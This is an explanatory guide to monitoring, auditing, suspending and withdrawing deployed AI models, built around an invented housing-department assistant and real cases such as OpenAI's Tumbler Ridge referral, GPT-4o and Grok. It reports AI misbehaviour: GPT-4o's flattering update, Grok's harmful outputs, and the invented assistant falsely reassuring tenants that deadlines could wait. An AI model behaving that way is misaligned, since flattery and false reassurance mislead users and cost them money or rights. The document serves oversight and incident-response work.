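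The public learned of the ban from the Wall Street Journal ten days after the attack. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting and had earlier considered alerting the authorities. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general said in September that the company had refused to give the province the shooter's conversations.

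| Step | Established | Disputed or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | OpenAI's system flagged the first account by June 2025 | How clearly the messages pointed to a real attack |
| Review | People considered whether to tell the police | Whether investigators recommended it |
| Decision | OpenAI banned the account and did not refer it | Who decided, and for what reasons |
| Outside notice | OpenAI contacted the police after the attack | Whether an earlier warning would have prevented it |
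| Follow-up | OpenAI missed the second account until the name was public | Whether anyone looked at the first case again |

Victims' families and the province are suing OpenAI. One complaint alleges that the company twice rejected its investigators' recommendation to make a referral, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI's global affairs team blocked the referral. OpenAI denies that concern for its image or valuation influenced the decision, and no court has ruled on these claims. A decision record naming the criterion, the advice and the person who decided would resolve much of what the parties now dispute.

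In its defence, OpenAI says ChatGPT declined more than 1,800 of the attacker's prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These replies may have been right, but none of them alerted anyone else to the danger. The housing department could have an officer review a tenant's conversations when the assistant repeatedly refuses that tenant's requests.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

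O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible over the previous months because a user may plan violence without mentioning the target, method and time to ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of its automated thresholds.

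The letter doesn't specify exactly when the new criteria took effect or whether OpenAI applied them to old cases. If they took effect before February 2026, reviewing recent bans again might have led OpenAI to report this account to the police in time. In March, Canada's AI minister asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

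Applying the referral criteria to a year of old cases would also show how many people they catch who would never have hurt anyone. These people are easy to overlook when judging, after a shooting, that the account should have been referred. The housing department should do such a review whenever it changes its own criteria.

### Missed danger, false reports and lost trust

Most automatic flags for a rare danger are false, so some people will always face questions about a joke, a novel or a bad day. Whether to report a case depends on how likely the danger is and on how much harm each mistake would do. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *M* is the harm from missing a real case that a report could have prevented, and *F* is the harm from a false report, then reporting is better when

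*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

The right threshold depends on who receives the report. A phone call from a housing officer does little harm if the worry is mistaken. If missing a real case is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary call, the officer should ring whenever the probability is above about 2%. An unexpected police visit can frighten a family or worsen a mental health crisis. If missing a real case is only four times as bad as a mistaken visit, the threshold is 20%. People will disagree about these ratios, and reviewers can estimate *p* only roughly, but different kinds of escalation should still have different thresholds.

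Reports can also discourage other people from asking for help. Suppose 40 tenants in danger tell the assistant about it each month, and the department recognises 30 of them. A stricter policy raises the share it recognises from 75% to 90%, but 10 of the 40 tenants stop mentioning the danger. The department now recognises 27 of the remaining 30, three fewer than before. This loss is hard to measure because tenants who keep quiet don't appear in the records.

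Gizmodo quotes Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, calling ChatGPT's conversations an "archive of human candor that has no precedent". Hitzig was discussing advertising, but fear of the police could also make users less candid. OpenAI's Sam Altman argued in July 2025 that conversations with AI should be as private as those with a therapist, as Smith (2025) reports. In December 2026, however, OpenAI told a court that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" about serious threats to identifiable people, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The law could treat privacy and the duty to warn separately, but in therapy the duty is an exception to confidentiality, so anyone arguing for the same privacy has to address that exception.

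The housing department can reduce the conflict by telling tenants in advance what it will pass on and to whom. If there is time, an officer should speak to the tenant before contacting anyone else. This is especially important with relatives, because someone the tenant named as a trusted contact two years ago may now be the person they fear.

### An audit of a sudden rise

In the invented department, the assistant escalates 120 cases to the duty officers in September and 240 in October. It handles 200,000 conversations in each of these four-week periods, so higher traffic isn't the cause. Chance would rarely move a count of 120 by more than about 33. Staff begin by grouping the cases by what triggered them.

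| Trigger | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home, such as no heating for a sick child | 50 | 74 |
| Violence at home | 30 | 33 |
| Risk of self-harm | 25 | 28 |
| Threat to staff | 15 | 105 |
| Total | 120 | 240 |

The weather explains the rise in unsafe homes. Conversations about broken heating and similar hazards rose from 5,000 to 7,400, and the assistant escalated 1% of them in both months. The small rises in the next two rows could easily be chance. Threats to staff account for 90 of the 120 extra cases, so the department splits those 105 cases further:

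- **By version:** 101 came after the first week of October, when someone added a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to pass on "any hostile message".
- **By reviewer:** the two duty officers take cases in turn, so their cases should be similar. One referred 18 of 60 to the police and the other referred 3 of 45.
- **By user group:** tenants who use translation software have 10% of all conversations but 48 of these 105 escalations.

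Two people from another team then read all 105 conversations without seeing what the duty officers had decided. They found 16 real threats, compared with 13 in September. Another 71 were angry remarks or figures of speech, many of which sound more violent in translation. For the other 18, neither the conversation nor the record gave any reason for the escalation.

Only 5 of the 21 cases referred to the police were among the 16 real threats. The auditors judge each referral by what the officer could have known, since the police may find nothing even when a referral was sensible. They conclude that the other 16 referrals were mistakes. The department tells the police, corrects its files and apologises to the tenants. It also has the two officers separately decide the same 20 old cases to find out where they read the criteria differently.

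The rise also delayed help for people in real danger. At half an hour per case, reviews took 120 hours in October instead of 60, and the typical wait for a review rose from 20 minutes to over an hour.

To find cases that the assistant should have escalated but didn't, staff read a random 200 of the 2,000 conversations that the classifier scored just below its threshold. Six should have gone to an officer, which suggests about 60 in the whole group, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 130. Staff also read 300 of the other 197,760 conversations and find no missed cases, but the true rate there could still be as high as 1%, or nearly 2,000 conversations. So they ask social services about recent emergencies involving tenants and check whether any of those tenants had written to the assistant beforehand.

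Five of the six missed cases involve violence at home. The tenants described it indirectly, for example by writing that a partner kept their phone or would not let an inspector in. The department removes the line about hostile messages and makes the software reject any escalation that doesn't include both a reason and the words that prompted it. The department also adds the five conversations, with names and addresses removed, to its fixed test prompts.

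## What to do when conduct changes and cannot be corrected

So far the invented housing department has fixed most of its assistant's faults with a new instruction, a software check or a phone call. Sometimes none of these works, or nobody can find the cause, and tenants keep using the assistant in the meantime. The department has to decide in advance how long it will keep trying to fix a fault and who can turn the assistant off.

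### The order of action

1. Preserve the evidence. Before anyone changes anything, staff save the conversations, system prompt, model version, retrieved documents and tool records, and stop the automatic deletion of transcripts. A script can do this in minutes.
2. Judge the severity. Staff ask what the worst result for a tenant could be, how many tenants it could affect, and how long they have before nobody can undo it.
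3. Protect the people at risk. An officer rings tenants who may act on a bad answer, without waiting to learn why the assistant gave it. If someone may be in danger, this comes first.
4. Limit the function. The department turns off the affected subject or tool, or the whole assistant if it can't separate the fault from the rest.
5. Correct the cause, changing one thing at a time.
6. Retest on live traffic, starting with a small share of it.
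7. Tell everyone affected what happened and what they should do.
8. Repair earlier outputs, including summaries in case files, notes in memory, bookings and decisions.

An engineer who starts at step 5 by editing the system prompt may lose the only copy of the faulty set-up, and won't know whether the edit or something else ended the fault. Under a related rule in the EU's AI Act, a company investigating a serious incident involving a high-risk system must tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes (European Commission, *Article 73*, current text).

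The retest in step 6 has to be large enough to show that the fault is now rare. By the 3/*n* rule used in the deletion tests, 150 conversations in a row without the fault make a fault rate above 2% unlikely, and about 1,500 make a rate above 0.2% unlikely. Officers also need to read conversations on other subjects, because a repair can do damage there. In Zhang and Esposito's model of the interview assistant, the effect of a repair is uncertain and can be negative.

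Companies often do too little at step 7. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced its flattering GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It has since promised to tell users about subtle changes too, and to list known limitations.

### What each remedy fixes and leaves

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt change | A missing or unclear instruction, within minutes | The model's underlying habit, and replies that don't follow the instruction |
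| Filter | Replies with recognisable wording, such as a wrong date | Paraphrases and omissions, plus good replies that it blocks |
| Rollback | A fault that arrived with a recent update | Older faults, and the loss of anything the update improved |
| Retraining | A habit that came from training | A long wait, and possibly new faults |
| Narrower scope | A fault confined to one subject or tool | Users who raise the subject anyway |
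| Human takeover | Cases that need judgement | Queues, and mistakes by staff |
| Suspension | New harm from the assistant's replies | Earlier harm, and people who relied on the service |
| Withdrawal | Doubt about whether the service will return | Everything the assistant has already put in files and memory |

A prompt change is the obvious first attempt because it is quick and easy to reverse, but it may only hide the fault. OpenAI published a command that starts its Codex assistant without the prompt line suppressing mentions of goblins, so anyone can see the behavior that the line was hiding. Retraining changes the model itself, but a deployer normally can't do it, and it may come too late for the next model if the developer has already started training it.

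The department can roll back only if the earlier version is still available. It can keep dated copies of its own system prompt, documents and code, but only the vendor can keep an old model running, so the contract should state how long each model version will stay available. Rolling back also does not correct errors the newer version has already made, such as a false summary it wrote last week.

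Most real responses combine several of these, as OpenAI's did when it changed the system prompt before rolling back the flattering update.

### When to stop trying

For a deployer, "cannot be corrected" means that the organisation can't bring the conduct back within agreed limits with the resources and time it has, even if someone could eventually repair the assistant. The department tests for this with five conditions. The limits in the last column are illustrative.

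| Condition | Test | Department's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cause unknown | Staff can't make the fault appear and disappear by changing one thing | 5 working days |
| Recurrence | The fault returns in live use after a fix that passed its tests | One failed fix |
| No safe earlier version | Saved conversations produce the fault in every version still available | All versions on offer |
| Vendor won't act | The vendor offers neither a repair nor a date for one | 5 working days after receiving the evidence |
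| Harm found too late | Staff can't find and reach the tenant before the harm becomes permanent | Any serious harm |

For the last condition, let *D* be the time it takes staff to notice a bad reply, *R* the time to reach the tenant, and *T* the time until nobody can undo the harm. Monitoring protects the tenant only if

*D* + *R* < *T*

Suppose the assistant tells a tenant to ignore a form that is due in six days. If officers read a sample of replies once a week and take up to two days to ring people, they may need nine days to warn the tenant. A better dashboard would not help that tenant. The department has to check such replies before sending them, or stop the assistant from giving them.

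The department applies these conditions only where a tenant could lose money, a legal right, a home or their safety. In those cases, if any one condition is met, the department suspends the affected function until someone with authority signs a reason to continue. The conditions would be too strict for small faults, such as an unexplained habit of mentioning goblins. Those can wait months for an explanation, and stopping the service for each one would keep it closed most of the time.

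The usual argument for continuing is that a fix is close. Suppose that a share *p* of conversations harms someone, that the average harm is *H*, and that *L* is the average loss to a tenant who has to manage without the assistant. Suspension does less harm when

*pH* > *L*

The number of days until the fix doesn't affect this comparison, because harm and inconvenience both build up for as long as they last. "We'll have it fixed by Friday" is therefore a weaker argument for leaving the assistant running than it sounds, unless stopping and restarting is disruptive. The department can do more about *L*. If tenants have a good alternative, suspending the assistant inconveniences them less, so the department can do it sooner.

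### Who can stop the service, and what replaces it

Rao and colleagues list responsibility for monitoring among the open questions in their NIST survey, so a deployer can't assume that someone else is doing it. The department names the people responsible in advance. Its levels, owners and deadlines are again illustrative.

| Level | Example | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Odd turns of phrase | Assistant team | Next planned update |
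| Moderate | Wrong office hours | Assistant team | 2 working days |
| Serious | A tenant may lose money or a right | Duty officer limits the function | 4 hours |
| Critical | Someone may be hurt or lose their home | Duty officer limits the function and calls the head of tenant services | 30 minutes |

The duty officer can turn off any function at any hour without asking permission. Only the head of tenant services or a named deputy can suspend the whole assistant, and only the director can withdraw it for good. Someone who isn't responsible for the assistant's budget or launch must approve any restart, because people who have promised a service to their superiors will find reasons to bring it back. The vendor cannot veto any of these decisions.

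Twice a year, the department practises suspending the assistant. The off switch has to stop pending bookings and scheduled messages as well as the chat window, and staff may discover during a practice that it doesn't.

People with authority to stop the service also need people who can repair it. Zhang and Esposito suggest looking at the queue of findings. If findings wait weeks for someone to work on them, the organisation is short of people to make repairs, and more monitoring would be a poor use of money.

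Replacing the assistant takes planning. Suppose that in 35,000 of the 50,000 weekly conversations, tenants ask questions that are answered on the department's web pages, and in 12,000 they log or check a repair, which they can do with a web form. The other 3,000 conversations need a person. At ten minutes each, they take 500 hours a week, or more than twelve full-time jobs. If the department can find only 300 hours of staff time, officers take cases of danger, eviction and broken heating first, and other tenants wait. Disabled tenants and those with limited English may find a web form much harder to use than the assistant, so the phone line needs interpreters.

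### Character.AI, Grok and GPT-4o

Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. A mother had sued the company a year earlier over the death of her 14-year-old son, and it had since tried a separate model for teenagers and activity reports for parents. In the announcement, the company acknowledged concerns about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when content controls work perfectly. If those concerns are justified, better filters could not have solved the problem, and more teenagers were put at risk during the year the company spent trying smaller remedies.

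The withdrawal also took away conversations that some teenagers valued, although four weeks' notice and a falling time limit made it gentler than a sudden stop. The ban depends on working out each user's age, so some adults have to prove theirs and some teenagers will get through.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, needed limits twice. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies on the social network X. xAI stopped its text replies, traced the fault to a code change that had been live for 16 hours, and removed it. The cause was known and the repair was quick, so this fault would not have met the department's test.

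In the second, worse case, people used Grok around the new year to edit photographs of real women and girls so that they appeared undressed or nearly so. On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make such pictures there, but subscribers still could, and the separate Grok app remained open to others. X did not announce a block for all users on editing real people into revealing clothing until about five days later, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok.

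The delay harmed the people in the photographs. Many had never used Grok, and no company can recall every copy of a picture. Suspending image editing on the first day would have been a minor loss to users by comparison. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned systems whose purpose is to make intimate images of identifiable people without consent. It also bans systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result if the provider lacks adequate safeguards, including measures to correct misuse that people report.

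Withdrawing a model can hurt users who are attached to it, as OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o shows. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people objected. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which could mean hundreds of thousands of people given ChatGPT's size. Some users wrote that they were losing a companion, or the only support that had worked for them, and that two weeks' notice was too short.

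OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because of low use, not harm, so the retirement doesn't show that the model's conduct was beyond correction. The objections don't show that keeping it would have been better for those users either, since strong distress at losing an assistant can be a sign of dependency. But dependent users are also the ones a sudden withdrawal is most likely to hurt. If the housing department withdraws its assistant for encouraging dependency, it should give longer notice, let tenants keep copies of their conversations and ring those it is worried about. For a fault like Grok's, it should withdraw the assistant without notice, because new people would be harmed each day it stayed in use.

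### Legal duties and their dates

The European Commission proposed a delay to the EU's AI Act in 2025, and the delay became law in July 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What they have to do | Start date |
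|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Monitor use, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend use if the system may present a risk | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as public assistance; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Monitor the system after release under a written plan | Probably the same dates |
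| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents within 15 days, deaths within 10, and widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 | Probably the same dates |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Keep a suicide and self-harm protocol, and remind known minors every three hours to take a break | 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 |

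The word "probably" is there because the amendment postponed only part of the Act. It did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, and the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. But those articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start later. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

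Public bodies may have longer to comply. If a high-risk system intended for public authorities is already in service when the rules start and its design doesn't change significantly, its provider and deployer have until 2 August 2030. The department's assistant probably isn't high-risk as long as it only answers questions and logs repairs, but a change of purpose could make it high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 26* is still a good model for any deployer. It requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that a system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the regulator without undue delay and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first, then the authorities. Serious incidents include serious harm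 to someone's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The Act also passes the reporting duty to the deployer if the deployer can't reach the provider. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's commentary on the Commission's draft guidance, a provider would count as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. The draft dates from September 2025, so deployers should check for a final version. They can send an incomplete first report and complete it later.

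SB 243 covers a much narrower set of products. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) reproduces the law, which defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations. An operator that doesn't maintain the protocol may not let such a chatbot engage with users, and people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, and this exclusion would probably cover a housing assistant. The case for excluding it would be weaker if the assistant remembered tenants and kept some of them company every night.

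California has since gone further for children. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that a law signed on 10 September 2026 will limit minors' time with chatbots, require safety plans and make operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to companies that develop the most powerful models. These developers have 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York to report incidents such as the theft of a model or a loss of control that could lead to catastrophic harm. A city that deploys someone else's model has no duty to report under either law, and a wrong answer about a rent form would not count as an incident.

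### A failed fix in the housing department

Every figure, owner and deadline in this example is invented. Some tenants receive rent support from an outside agency and have to return a form each year to keep it. The agency rejects late forms. A support worker complains that the assistant told a tenant the form could wait until after an appointment, and the tenant lost the rent support.

An officer reads 100 of the week's 1,000 conversations about the form and finds similar mistakes in six. That suggests about 60 a week, with a plausible range of 30 to 125.

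| Day | What happens | Owner | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The officer saves the records, rates the fault as serious and replaces answers about the form with a fixed message to check the date on the letter | Duty officer | 4 hours |
| 1–2 | Staff ring the six tenants, and others who asked about forms due that week | Rent team | 24 hours |
| 3 | Staff correct a guidance page that gave a longer deadline for another form, then find no mistakes in 200 test conversations | Assistant team | 5 working days to find the cause |
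| 4–10 | The assistant answers again in 200 live conversations; officers read them all the same day and find four mistakes | Quality officer | Any mistake restores the fixed message |
| 11 | Both earlier versions still on offer make the same mistakes, and the vendor has only acknowledged the report it received on day 4 | Assistant team | 5 working days for the vendor |
| 12 | Officers read 300 conversations on all subjects and find false reassurance about a deadline in four | Quality officer | Suspend at 0.5% or more |
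| 12 | The department suspends the assistant | Head of tenant services | Same day |

The fix passed its tests because all 200 test conversations began with a question about the form. The mistakes in live use came late in conversations about something else, when a worried tenant asked whether a deadline really mattered and the assistant tried to be comforting. The guidance page was wrong, but it wasn't the main cause of these mistakes.

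By day 11 the fault had met three of the five conditions: it had recurred after a fix, no earlier version was safe, and the vendor had not acted. The department could still have kept the assistant open with the fixed message in place. The check on day 12 ruled that out, because the false reassurance also affected appeals, inspections and housing applications, so turning off one subject would not contain it. The rate of four in 300 (1.3%) amounts to about 670 conversations a week, with a plausible range of 260 to 1,700.

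Suspension is a closer decision than it looks. If one in five of these tenants misses a deadline as a result, *p* is 0.27%, and suspension is right only if a missed deadline is at least about 375 times as bad as a conversation without the assistant. A tenant who loses six months of support at $200 a month loses $1,200, so the extra trouble for everyone else would have to average less than about $3 a conversation. The head of tenant services judges that suspension meets this test, because most tenants can use the web pages or the repair form, and some of those who lose support could later lose their homes.

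The department can test a replacement without exposing tenants to it. Officers now answer 3,000 messages a week by hand, and a different model drafts replies that they check before sending. The department will reopen the assistant to a tenth of tenants if 600 consecutive drafts about deadlines contain no false reassurance, which would put the likely rate below 0.5%. If no version passes within 60 days, the director will withdraw the assistant permanently.

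Staff then turn to the earlier replies. Transcripts from the past six months contain 26,000 conversations about the form, too many to read, so the department asks the agency which of the 9,000 tenants involved lost their support after missing the date. The agency names 700, and staff spend about 58 hours reading one relevant conversation for each. In 210 of these, the assistant had told the tenant not to worry about the deadline. The agency agrees to accept late forms from those 210 tenants because the department can show it the exact replies. The oldest transcripts were still available only because the duty officer had stopped their deletion on the first day.
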